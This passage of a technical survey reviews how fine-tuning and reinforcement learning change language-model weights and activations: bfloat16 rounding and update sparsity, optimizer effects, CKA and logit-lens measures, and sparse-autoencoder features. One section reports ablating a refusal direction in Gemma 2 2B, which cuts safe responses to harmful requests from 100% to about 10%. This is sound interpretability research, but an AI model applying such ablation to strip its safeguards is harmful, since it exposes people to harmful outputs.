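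Whether a small update has any lasting effect depends on how the training program stores the weights. If it stores them only in bfloat16, rounding permanently erases the update. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026) estimates that this happens to 79% to 99% of updates in two robot-control models at a learning rate of 0.0001. Most language-model training keeps a master copy in float32, a 32-bit format with about seven significant digits, and rounds it to bfloat16 for each computation. Small updates then add up in the master copy until the rounded value changes.

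Rounding can also raise the rank of the change. Suppose fine-tuning adds 0.00003 to every entry of a weight matrix, which is a change of rank one. In bfloat16, the change disappears wherever the old weight was near 0.02 and remains wherever it was near 0.001. The stored difference is then non-zero only at the scattered positions of the small weights, and a matrix like that usually has a high rank. For the same reason, merging a LoRA update into a bfloat16 file can leave some weights unchanged and produce a difference with a higher rank than the adapter had.

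### The small subnetwork in reinforcement learning

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce supplied answers. In reinforcement learning, it usually writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared public models before and after each kind of training. The paper counted preference methods such as DPO as reinforcement learning, although DPO learns from a fixed set of better and worse answers.

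With a tolerance of 0.00001, between 68.5% and 96.0% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 6% to 15% after supervised fine-tuning. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86% of weights were unchanged after more than 8,000 training steps. Some of the unchanged shares are much lower at the stricter tolerances reported in an appendix.

| Model after training | Method | Unchanged, tolerance 0.00000001 | Unchanged, tolerance 0.00001 |
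|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath 7B | GRPO | 68.1% | 68.5% |
| Tulu 3 8B | DPO | 76.0% | 81.4% |
| Tulu 3 70B | DPO | 87.6% | 95.2% |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | PPO | 52.5% | 80.8% |
| Eurus 7B | KTO | 71.8% | 96.0% |

GRPO and PPO have the model generate answers during training, while KTO learns from fixed data. The highest figure in the headline range depends heavily on the tolerance, but the contrast with supervised fine-tuning remains, since even 52% is far above 15%.

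The changed weights were spread fairly evenly over layers and types of matrix, except that the normalization layers hardly changed. This may be due to rounding, because normalization factors are usually much larger than the entries of a weight matrix, so small changes to them are more likely to be rounded away. On average, the change to each matrix had more than 99% of the maximum possible rank.

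Mukherjee and colleagues then tested whether training only the changed weights was enough. They identified the weights that had changed by the end of a run, returned to the starting model, and repeated the training with a mask that froze all the others. The masked runs scored slightly higher on average than the full ones, at 41.9 against 40.3 for DPO and 72.2 against 69.8 for PRIME, an algorithm that also scores intermediate steps. The masked and full models matched on 94.0% of weights for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME.

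Most of that agreement was automatic, because the masked run froze exactly the weights that full training had left unchanged. If the runs were about as sparse as the released DPO and PRIME models, roughly two thirds of the weights that were free to move ended within 0.00001 of their values in the full run. All weights agreed to within 0.0001, but this is a loose test because, at the learning rate of 0.0000005, a weight needs about 200 typical steps in one direction to move that far. These particular weights may not have been needed for the good scores, since Adewuyi and colleagues also matched full reinforcement learning using random masks over 1% of the weights.

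Separate runs tended to change the same weights. When only the random seed differed, 60.5% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 36.7% expected by chance. When the seed, dataset and algorithm all differed, 59.1% of the weights changed in one run also changed in the other, and 33.2% in the reverse comparison, compared with 23.0% and 12.9% expected by chance. These chance figures assume that every weight is equally likely to register a change, but in bfloat16 small weights do so far more easily than large ones. Two runs could therefore overlap this much without having pushed the weights in related directions.

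### A stricter count

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, replaced the fixed tolerance with one that scales with the weight. A weight $w$ with the new value $\hat w$ counts as unchanged only if

$$|\hat w-w|\le 0.001\,\max(|w|,|\hat w|).$$

Two different bfloat16 values always differ by more than 0.39% of the larger one, so a weight counts as unchanged only if its values before and after fine-tuning are identical. By this test, reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left 0.6% to 18.8% unchanged.

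| Starting model | Training | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B Base | Supervised, mathematics | 18.8% |
| Qwen3 14B Base | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 68.3% |
| Qwen3 8B Base | Supervised, mathematics and code | 0.6% |
| The model from the previous row | Reinforcement learning, mathematics and code | 69.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 53.8% |
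| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Reinforcement learning, mixed subjects | 36.3% |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 91.7% |

The two 14B models make the fairest comparison, because they started from the same weights and reached similar scores in mathematics. The stricter test only partly explains the lower range, because most of the models also differ from those of Mukherjee and colleagues.

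Other counts also show that reinforcement learning changes fewer weights than supervised fine-tuning. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) reports that about 20% of weights moved by more than 0.00001 in reinforcement learning and 93% in supervised fine-tuning. The overall size of the change differed more, with an average norm of about 0.03 for reinforcement learning and 7.4 for supervised fine-tuning. *Sparsity Curse* (2026), a study of merging fine-tuned models, finds 12% and 22% of weights unchanged in two supervised models, and that the share of unchanged weights falls as reinforcement learning continues.

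Zhu and colleagues compared five models that different developers had trained from the same 1.5-billion-parameter base, to check whether separate runs change the same weights. In the query matrix of the 13th layer, the average Jaccard overlap between the sets of changed weights was 0.58, against 0.43 by chance, and the other matrices gave similar results. The changed weights formed stripes, mostly along rows in the query, key and value matrices and along columns in the attention output matrix. In a training run that Zhu and colleagues did themselves, the stripes were visible after 240 steps and stayed in place at 1,200 steps, while the number of changed weights kept growing.

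Raising the learning rate removed most of the sparsity. Zhu and colleagues therefore call sparsity a superficial effect and consider the shared footprint the more important finding.

### One training step at a time

In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) compared weights before and after single training steps instead of whole runs. They trained five models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on competition mathematics with GRPO, at a learning rate of 0.000003. After each step, about 99% of the weights had the same bfloat16 value as before. Yet about 99% of the gradients were non-zero, so nearly all the unchanged weights had non-zero gradients.

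The optimizer accounts for much of this. Adam divides a running average of a weight's gradient, $\hat m$, by the square root of a running average of its square, $\hat v$:

$$\Delta w=-\eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon}.$$

If all the gradients were ten times smaller, the numerator and denominator would shrink together and the step would barely change. A typical step is therefore about as large as the learning rate $\eta$, and with common default settings no step can exceed $10\eta$. A step has to exceed roughly $|w|/256$ to move a weight $w$ from the middle of its rounding interval into the next one. At this learning rate, a typical step is large enough only for weights smaller than about 0.0008 in magnitude, and 94.8% to 97.6% of the weights in these models are larger.

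In Miahi and Belilovsky's experiments, the learning rate rose from zero to its full value over the first 20 steps of training. Sparsity began near 100%, was lowest when the learning rate peaked, and then recovered as Adam's running averages settled.

Engineers can use this sparsity to save bandwidth. Reinforcement learning often runs on two sets of machines, one for training and one for generating answers, and the second set constantly needs new weights. Miahi and Belilovsky sent only the changed bfloat16 values, which reduced each transfer for a 7-billion-parameter model from 14 GB to about 108 MB, and the receiving machines reconstructed the weights exactly. Two other projects with the same purpose report similar sparsity. In *AuroraRL* (2026), 1.12% of the weights of Qwen3 4B changed in one step. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) found about 99% sparsity in the bfloat16 values, which it attributes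 partly to rounding of a nearly dense float32 update.

Rounding of single steps only partly explains sparsity over a whole run. With a float32 master copy, 3,000 steps of 0.000001 in one direction would move a weight by 0.003, enough to change the stored value of almost any weight, so many steps must cancel out. If their directions were random, a weight would typically move about $\sqrt{3000}\times 0.000001$, or 0.000055, just short of the 0.000061 needed to change the stored value of a weight near 0.02.

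*Do We Need Adam?* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports a measurement that fits this rough estimate. The cosine similarity between each new gradient and the running average of earlier ones was 0.997 in supervised fine-tuning and −0.007 in reinforcement learning. A weight keeps moving in one direction when its gradients are consistent, but often ends up near where it started when they are unrelated. Reinforcement learning could therefore leave more weights unchanged than supervised fine-tuning, even at the same learning rate.

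### Three explanations and their predictions

Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) attribute the small number of weights changed by reinforcement learning to its use of near-policy data, meaning text close to what the model already writes. The model gives such text a high probability, so little has to change. Zhu and colleagues instead emphasize the geometry of the pretrained weights, which they think steers training towards certain parts of each matrix. Miahi and Belilovsky attribute the sparsity to rounding at the low learning rates that reinforcement learning needs. In their runs, rates above about 0.000005 made training unstable.

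| Experiment | Near-policy data | Geometry | Rounding at low rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on another model's text at the same learning rate | Denser change | Denser change | About the same |
| Raise the learning rate on the same data | No clear prediction | Denser, but still uneven | Denser |
| Store the weights in float32 | Still sparse | Dense, but uneven | Dense |
| Compare runs among weights of equal size | No clear prediction | Runs favour the same positions | No reason for runs to agree |

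The three accounts overlap. Zhu and colleagues accept that rounding makes the sparsity visible, but argue that it cannot explain why those particular weights visibly change. In their 2026 paper, Mukherjee and colleagues also attribute the sparsity to many near-zero updates combined with rounding. Miahi and Belilovsky cite a finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that training purely in float32 removes the sparsity. That finding rules out that most weights receive no update, but near-policy data could still make the updates smaller.

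### Near-policy data and the learning rate

Mukherjee and colleagues supported their 2025 explanation with cases that separate the type of training from the source of the text. In rejection sampling, a model writes many answers and then receives supervised fine-tuning on the correct ones. Two models trained this way kept 91.2% and 69.4% of their weights unchanged, even though the training was supervised. By contrast, a model trained with DPO on unfamiliar text kept less than 8% of its weights unchanged. They also tested whether a penalty for moving away from the starting model's output probabilities caused the sparsity. The penalty made little difference, as 69.8% of weights stayed unchanged with it and 68.8% without it.

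These comparisons mix runs with different settings. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, looked up the learning rates behind the 2025 study's main comparisons. The median was 0.000005 for supervised fine-tuning, ten times the median of 0.0000005 for reinforcement learning and preference methods.

Learning rate alone doesn't explain those results either. One model in the study, trained with a preference method called ORPO, used a learning rate of 0.000008 and kept 77% of its weights unchanged. Two supervised Tulu models used lower rates, 0.000005 and 0.000002, but kept at most 15% unchanged. The ORPO model also fits poorly with the near-policy explanation, because it learned from fixed preference data without earlier supervised fine-tuning on that data. The number of steps and the consistency of the gradients may account for the difference.

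Piskorz and colleagues ran a test using distillation, in which a small student model learns to match a larger teacher's probabilities for each next token. They varied whether the training text came from the student or the teacher and kept the other settings nearly constant. They trained all the weights of Llama 3.2 1B for 150 steps on medicine, science and arithmetic, with three seeds per setting and a tolerance of 0.000001.

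Between 85.3% and 89.6% of weights were unchanged at a learning rate of 0.00001, and between 51.9% and 60.0% at 0.00005. In every matched comparison, training on the teacher's text changed no more weights than training on the student's own text, which is the opposite of what the near-policy explanation predicts. This is the best evidence that the learning rate matters more than the source of the text. However, distillation gives the student a detailed target at every token, whereas reinforcement learning usually gives one score for a whole answer, so the result may not fully apply to reinforcement learning.

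Miahi and Belilovsky tested outdated text in reinforcement learning itself, training the model on answers it had written up to 31 steps earlier. Each step still left more than 98.5% of weights unchanged. This is weaker evidence, because the model's text changes very little over 31 steps.

### The geometry of the pretrained weights

Zhu and colleagues describe three "gates" that shape how reinforcement learning changes the weights. First, each training step keeps the model's output probabilities close to their previous values, which limits how far the weights can move. Second, the structure of the pretrained matrix steers this small movement away from its principal directions, those with the largest singular values. Third, bfloat16 rounding hides the smallest changes.

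The mathematics supports a limit on size better than it supports a preferred direction. Let $\gamma_k$ be the gap between the $k$-th and the next singular value of the original matrix. The largest angle $\varphi$ by which its top $k$ directions rotate then satisfies

$$\sin\varphi\le\frac{\|\Delta W\|_2}{\gamma_k}.$$

Any sufficiently small update meets this condition, whether or not it comes from reinforcement learning. For a gap of 0.5, the formula limits the rotation to at most about 3.4 degrees when the change has norm 0.03, but sets no limit when the norm is 7.4. Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning rotated the principal directions much less than supervised fine-tuning did and left the singular values almost unchanged. But if reinforcement learning's updates are hundreds of times smaller, as in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, size alone could produce this difference. Comparing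 updates of equal norm would separate the effect of size from that of the training method.

To find out which individual weights reinforcement learning changes least often, Zhu and colleagues rebuilt each matrix using only its largest singular values and called the largest entries of the result principal weights. Visible changes fell on principal weights less often than expected by chance, and on small weights more often. Rounding would also produce this pattern, because principal weights are often large and a large weight must change more before the change survives rounding.

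They also altered the geometry directly. In one layer of Qwen3 4B, they rotated the value and output matrices without changing the function the layer computed. In another layer, they also reordered the attention heads. The overlap with an ordinary run fell to chance level in the altered layers and stayed high in the rest. This shows that the footprint depends on the particular numbers in the pretrained matrices. However, the experiment does not separate the effect of geometry from that of rounding, because the rotation also changes which entries are small, and reordering the heads moves those entries.

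### Training only principal or non-principal weights

Training with a mask can test whether principal weights are worse to train, rather than just slower to show a change. Zhu and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on mathematics with several fixed masks. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks.

| Weights trained | Share of weights | After 320 steps | After 500 steps |
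|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.4% | 58.6% |
| Principal | 50% | 53.8% | 55.4% |
| Non-principal | 50% | 55.4% | 56.9% |
| Small | 59% | 56.7% | 57.8% |
| Non-principal or small | 74% | 56.2% | 58.4% |
| Random | 74% | 55.3% | 56.9% |

Training only the principal weights gave the lowest score at both measurements, 1.5 to 1.6 points below training an equal number of non-principal weights. The model's output probabilities also moved away from the base model's more slowly in that run than in any other, so it was learning less. The mask that combined non-principal and small weights followed full training most closely. It beat a random mask of the same size by 0.9 points at the first measurement and 1.5 at the second.

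The ordering fits the geometric explanation, but the gaps are small and the experiment has no random mask at 50%. Rounding could also contribute, because the forward pass uses bfloat16 weights, so changes to large weights take longer to affect the model's answers. An advantage for small weights is not specific to reinforcement learning. When Ilin and colleagues compared masks in supervised fine-tuning, the one that selected the smallest weights did best.

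Zhu and colleagues found further support in PiSSA, a version of LoRA whose two factors start from the principal directions of the pretrained matrix. In reinforcement learning, PiSSA gave no clear gain over ordinary LoRA, and at higher learning rates it often collapsed earlier. This suggests that training along the principal directions works poorly. A simpler possibility is that PiSSA's factors start out larger, so the same learning rate changes the merged matrix more.

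### Rank and the choice of optimizer

Rounding can turn a low-rank update into one of high rank, so the nearly full rank that Mukherjee and colleagues measured in 2025 does not show that thousands of directions matter. Singular values are more informative. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) finds that the first singular value of the weight difference is notably large and that the rest soon settle into a slow decline. The many smaller values together still make up almost all of the sum of squares.

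The first direction may nevertheless matter most for behaviour. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) keeps only that direction, scales it up to the size of the whole difference, and reports that it accounts for most of the gains in reasoning. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* finds that the direction is too small to have an effect without this scaling. Zhu and colleagues cite a compatible result, that rank-one LoRA can match full training in reinforcement learning.

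Changing the optimizer changes sparsity and rank. Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) replaced AdamW with plain gradient descent, which multiplies each gradient by one learning rate and doesn't enlarge small gradients. For Qwen3 8B, the share of unchanged weights rose from 91.3% to 99.99%, and the effective rank fell from about 88% of the maximum to 26%. Average accuracy on six benchmarks was almost the same, 70.0% with plain gradient descent and 69.5% with AdamW.

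Adding momentum to plain gradient descent left the sparsity at 99.99%, while RMSProp, which scales each weight's step as Adam does but has no momentum, lowered it to 86.5%. Adam's scaling therefore makes so many of the changes large enough to detect. The 99.99% figure is probably too high, because the count used the tolerance of 0.00001 and so missed real changes in small weights. Even if the figure is correct, the remaining 0.01% of this model is about 800,000 weights, ten times as many numbers as in a soft prompt of 20 vectors.

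## How activations change across layers and positions

A fine-tuned model can share all or nearly all of its weights with the base model and still have different activations in most layers and at most positions. Comparing weights therefore cannot show how far a change spreads when the model processes text.

### How a local change spreads

Let $h_m$ be the base model's residual stream as it enters sub-layer $m$, with a vector for every position, and let $\delta_m$ be the difference between the fine-tuned model and the base model at that point. If training left sub-layer $m$ itself unchanged, the difference after it is

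$$\delta_{m+1}=\delta_m+\big[F_m(h_m+\delta_m)-F_m(h_m)\big].$$

The first term is the old difference, which the "+ input" in every sub-layer carries upward. The bracket is the frozen sub-layer's response to its altered input. Higher layers can enlarge the difference, shrink it or change its direction, but it disappears only if their responses cancel it exactly.

Suppose training changes one neuron in the tenth layer of the 32-layer LLaMA model. The neuron's 12,288 weights are about 0.0002% of the total. Activations in the first nine layers do not change. In the tenth, the residual stream changes wherever the neuron's contribution $a_i d_i$ changes. From the eleventh layer on, attention spreads the change to later positions, including those where the neuron is inactive. Positions before the first affected one stay the same, because they cannot attend to later ones. The spread to later layers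 and positions explains why Xu and colleagues, in their work on NeFT, found large changes in the use of neurons they had not trained.

A soft prompt or prefix comes before all the content, so every content position can attend to it. Its share of attention is never exactly zero, so it shifts each head's output towards its own values at every content position, unless the output already matches them. In the lowest layer with a prefix, the ratios of attention among content positions stay the same as in the base model, but they can change in the layers above, which receive altered vectors. If only the upper layers have a prefix, activations in the layers below are identical to the base model's.

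A change that reaches every position may still be tiny. Each sub-layer rescales the residual stream before using it, so a change of norm 1 matters more when the stream has norm 10 than when it has norm 100.

### What each measure can miss

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two activation vectors at the same position. It ignores their lengths, and a large component that both vectors share can hide differences in the other components. The vectors (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9999, but they are at right angles once the shared 100 is removed. Vectors with a high cosine similarity can also differ more than the value suggests. If two vectors of equal length have a cosine similarity of 0.96, the difference between them is 28% as long as either one.

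CKA, or centred kernel alignment, compares whole sets of activations. Put the base model's activations for many inputs in the rows of a matrix $X$ and the fine-tuned model's in $Y$, and subtract the average of each column. Then

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F}.$$

CKA is high if inputs with similar activations in one model also have similar activations in the other. It doesn't change if all the activations are rotated, multiplied by a constant or shifted by the same vector. For example, adding (10, 0) to the activations (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1) gives an average cosine similarity of 0.16 between the old and new vectors, while CKA stays at 1. CKA therefore doesn't detect the nearly constant shift that narrow fine-tuning often leaves. The distance between the two models' average activations, called the mean shift, measures it directly.

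Researchers can also use the logit lens, which applies the model's output head to an intermediate layer's activations as if that layer were the last. It measures how well the head can predict the right answer from those activations, so it misses changes that only later layers use. Full fine-tuning can also change the head, which may raise a layer's score even if its activations stay the same.

A sparse autoencoder describes an activation $h$ with a dictionary of features:

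$$z=\text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h-b_{\text{dec}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Only a few entries of $z$ are non-zero for any one token. The error, $h-\hat h$, is the part of $h$ that the dictionary cannot represent. The dictionary has to stay fixed while the model changes. *Null-step control for SAE feature drift* reports that retraining the autoencoder changes its features even when the language model is the same.

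Even with a fixed dictionary, the result depends on whether averaging comes before or after taking the size of the change. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) defines a feature's drift as the change in its mean activation. *From Weights to Features* (2026), which studies LoRA, averages the size of the feature's change over tokens. If training activates a feature on the half of the examples where it was inactive and deactivates it on the other half, the first measure can be zero while the second is large.

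### Prefixes and LoRA at one layer

Wang and colleagues, who developed PrefixMemory-Tuning, measured CKA between Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and several fine-tuned versions of it. They used activations from layer 18, in the middle of the model, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

| Method | CKA with the base model, layer 18 |
|---|---|
| LoRA | 0.998 |
| PrefixMemory-Tuning | 0.943 |
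| Prefix, 16 positions | 0.880 |
| Prefix, 32 positions | 0.824 |
| Prefix, 64 positions | 0.796 |

LoRA changed the model's weights but hardly changed these activations. The prefixes changed the activations much more without changing any weights, and longer prefixes had a larger effect. This shows that unchanged weights do not guarantee similar activations, but the result comes from one layer of one model, so it does not establish that prefixes generally change activations more than LoRA does.

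The setup may account for part of the gap. Unlike LoRA, a prefix changes the activations before any training, so some of the prefixes' drift could have existed from the start. Measuring an untrained prefix would show how much. The learning rate of 0.00002 is also low for LoRA, which would tend to keep the LoRA model close to the base model.

More drift did not mean better performance either. In the classification tests on this model, PrefixMemory-Tuning was more accurate than both LoRA and an ordinary prefix, but its CKA was between theirs.

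These scores reflect more than changes in the attention pattern. A prefix also adds its own values to each head's output, which changes the activations even where the attention ratios among content positions stay fixed, and the feed-forward layers then respond to the result. Wang and colleagues treat the scores as a close approximation of changes in the attention pattern because both prefix methods act only within attention, but that reading is too narrow.

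### Drift by layer

The measured change in activations can depend heavily on which layer a researcher picks. In *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, Prasanth K (2026) trained LoRA on the attention matrices of Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers, using 10,000 examples of instructions and answers. The table gives the average length of the difference between the residual streams of the original and fine-tuned models, and the CKA between them.

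| Layer | Length of difference, rank 4 | Length of difference, rank 32 | CKA, rank 4 | CKA, rank 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18 | 22 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| 18 | 61 | 74 | 0.987 | 0.960 |
| 22 | 81 | 93 | 0.983 | 0.955 |
| 32 | 188 | 193 | 0.971 | 0.973 |
| 38 | 321 | 331 | 0.938 | 0.950 |

The activation difference is 15 to 18 times as long at layer 38 as at layer 5. It probably grows less relative to the residual stream, which usually gets longer with depth, but CKA, which ignores overall scale, falls with depth too. The number of trained parameters was a poor guide to the size of the difference. Rank 32 has eight times as many as rank 4, yet its difference at layer 38 is only 3% longer.

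Prasanth K equates the difference with $BAx$, the output of the adapter's two thin matrices, which is correct for a single adapted matrix and a given input. But at layer 38, the difference also includes the effects of the adapters in the layers below and the frozen layers' responses to them.

Full fine-tuning gives a similar profile. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared the published base and supervised versions of Mistral 7B and of OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In the 32-billion-parameter model, CKA between the two versions stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56, then fell to about 0.94 in the final layer. The mean shift was below 1 through most of the model but exceeded 12 at the end.

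Some of this late rise may come from changes accumulating through the residual stream, but Zhao and colleagues found that the total change in each layer's attention matrices was largest in the upper layers. Activations were also much larger there, which inflates an absolute measure such as the mean shift.

Small weight changes can affect the deeper layers. *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the success of full fine-tuning of image models on a few examples to small adjustments spread across the weights, which together reshape high-level features.

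### Change and causal importance

The layers that change most are not necessarily the ones the model relies on most for the task. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) measured change and reliance separately in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*. They fully fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, Qwen2 0.5B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 2 7B on sentiment classification, question answering and English-to-French translation, with two datasets for each task.

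To measure change, they compared each head's attention before and after training, applied the logit lens and computed CKA. To measure importance, they used edge attribution patching, which scores the connections between components such as attention heads and feed-forward layers:

1. Run the fine-tuned model on a normal input $x$ and a corrupted input $x'$. For sentiment, for example, a mask token replaces the words that reveal the reviewer's opinion.
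2. Record how the corruption changes the activation $a_v$ that a connection delivers to component $v$.
3. Multiply this change by the gradient of the task score $\mathcal L$, which is based on the margin between the correct answer and the best wrong one:

$$S_{u\to v}=\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_x\big\langle \nabla_{a_v}\mathcal L(x),\;a_v(x)-a_v(x')\big\rangle\Big|.$$

Because these scores are estimated from gradients, Li and colleagues checked them by replacing activations directly. Corrupting the 400 highest-scoring connections lowered performance by 79% to 86%, compared with 44% to 67% for 400 random ones. The ranking is therefore informative, although the large effect of random connections suggests that the rest of the model matters too.

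CKA fell most in roughly the last tenth of the layers, and the logit lens also showed improvement mainly in later layers. The important connections were concentrated in a few layers, often not the ones whose attention had changed most. Li and colleagues conclude that the amount of change is only weakly related to causal importance.

That conclusion needs a careful reading because the method measures how much the fine-tuned model depends on a component. The base model may already have depended on it just as much, since a component can be essential to the task without needing retraining. To test whether a change matters, one could copy a single component's activation from the fine-tuned model into the base model and see whether the new behaviour appears.

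Li and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on one task usually made the models worse at a different kind of task, and the drop tended to be larger when the important connections for the two tasks overlapped more. They therefore froze the components that two tasks shared, trained the rest on the first task, and tested the model on the second. Performance on the second task was better than after ordinary full fine-tuning in all nine combinations, by 4% to 46% on Llama 3.2 1B and by 2% to 84% on Qwen2 0.5B.

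These gains are relative and may be small in absolute terms. For instance, training Qwen2 on film reviews cut its score on one translation dataset by 88%. Freezing gave a relative gain of 78% for one sentiment-and-translation pair, which would raise such a score from 12% to only 21% of its original level. The test also lacked a comparison run that froze an equal number of randomly chosen components. Freezing almost any large part of a model can reduce interference, partly because the model then learns less of the new task, and the results do not include performance on the first task. The test supports the idea that shared components contribute to the damage, but does not show that they are the best ones to freeze.

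Training different layers separately gives more evidence that drift is a poor predictor of where training helps. Zhao and colleagues applied LoRA only to a middle block of layers in OLMo2 7B, where activations had been relatively stable. The model then solved 37.5% of the GSM8K school mathematics problems, compared with 28% when LoRA was applied to all layers. Training only the bottom or top fifth of the layers worked less well.

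Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *L2-LoRA*, favour higher layers. They added noise to the input of Llama 2 7B, restored the original activation at one layer and position, and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer. After fine-tuning on mathematics or code, the layers with the largest effect were higher up than in the base model. When they trained one layer at a time with LoRA on mathematics, higher layers also gave larger gains and smaller losses on general questions, though both were about one or two percentage points. The two results can both be right, because a single high layer may be more useful than a single low one even if a block in the middle works best.

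### Features that shift while activations stay almost parallel

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* measured the same drift with raw activations and with sparse-autoencoder features. It fully fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on four tasks, using 50 examples for tool calling and 2,000 for each of the others. The features came from frozen autoencoders trained on the original model. The table gives average cosine similarity with the original model at the end of training.

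| Training task | Activations, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | Features, layer 7 | Features, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.996 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 0.996 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.873 |

Feature similarity falls steeply, but part of the contrast comes from the measures. The encoder subtracts a fixed vector before it computes the features, which can remove much of the component that all activations share. Each feature also stays at zero until its input passes a threshold, so with a threshold of 1, a rise in input from 0.99 to 1.01 switches the feature from 0 to 1.01. The study has no control that measures how much adding random vectors of the same length as the real differences would lower feature similarity.

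The drift also spread across more directions at greater depth. At layer 7, the leading direction accounted for 68% to 89% of the variation in the difference between the models, depending on the task. At layer 22, the leading direction accounted for only 17% to 33%. This fits the account of how changes spread, since each layer in between can add new directions.

The study's claims about particular kinds of feature are less well supported. Code-related features made up 40% of those that switched on or off at layer 22 after the sentence task, but this is only four features out of ten. The study also concludes that safety training affects early layers unusually strongly, because 30 features switched at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. However, these counts come from taking ten features for each direction that passed a statistical threshold, so they reflect three directions at layer 7 and one at layer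 22. Feature similarity fell more at layer 22 than at layer 7 for safety training, as it did for the other tasks.

### Whether fine-tuning reuses old features

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, argue that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features activate and rarely needs new ones. They trained autoencoders with 65,536 features on six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, then applied them to the corresponding chat models. Moving from ordinary text to conversations increased the unexplained variance by about 5%, and moving from the base model to the chat model added another 2% to 3%, so the autoencoders still described the chat models fairly well.

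An earlier post, *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, had found similar transfer and attributed it to the similarity of the two models' activations. Galichin and colleagues tested this explanation on tokens where the activations were less similar. In the median model, 13% to 17% of tokens had a cosine similarity below 0.9, depending on the layer. On those tokens, the two models shared only about 18 to 67 of the 100 features active in each, a Jaccard overlap of 0.1 to 0.5.

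Galichin and colleagues then looked at refusal in Gemma 2 2B. The average difference between the chat model's activations on harmful and harmless requests gives a direction that controls refusal. They approximated this direction with the 64 features that responded most strongly to harmful requests in the chat model. Removing the approximate direction from the chat model's activations lowered the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%. Adding it made the model refuse about half of a set of harmless requests. When they instead chose the 64 features that responded most strongly in the base model, removing the resulting direction lowered the share of safe responses only to about 70%, and adding it caused almost no refusals. The two sets had only five features in common.

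This is good causal evidence that features already in the base dictionary can control refusal after fine-tuning, but not that they account for all of the refusal behavior, because the approximate direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.51 with the true one. Some of the difference in active features may also come from the prompt format, since the chat model received its usual conversation markers and the base model did not.

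*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* and *Feature Drift* both report that a different set of the base model's features becomes active after training. Their figures for raw activations are also compatible, because average similarity can stay high even when a minority of tokens change a lot. For example, if 15% of tokens had a cosine similarity of 0.8 and the rest 0.99, the average would be 0.96. The papers differ mainly in emphasis, with the first describing broad disruption, including of unrelated features, and the second describing useful reassignment.

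A frozen dictionary can't rule out new features, because it describes every change in terms of features it already has. New ones would appear in the reconstruction error. On the tokens that Galichin and colleagues selected, the squared error was 30% to 70% as large as the squared difference between the base and chat activations, which is large enough to contain new features. A crosscoder instead learns a single dictionary from both models' activations, so it can include features found in only one of them. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* used crosscoders on models fine-tuned to reason step by step and found that training repurposed shared features and suppressed some that only the base model had.

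The new features that Prasanth K seems to find in LoRA may be little more than random directions. New autoencoders trained on the activation differences learned directions whose closest matches in the base dictionary had an average cosine similarity of 0.071. Prasanth K compares this with the value of about zero expected for one random pair of vectors, but the best match among 16,384 random directions in 3,584 dimensions would average about 0.067. The learned directions were therefore almost exactly as far from the base dictionary as random ones, perhaps because many had barely moved from their random starting values. The base dictionary also reconstructed the differences very badly, but it was trained on whole activations, so Galichin and colleagues' test on whole activations is fairer. Prasanth K also reports that the adapted model gave the same outputs as the base model on test prompts,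 which prevented any causal test of the features.

### Coverage of the different methods

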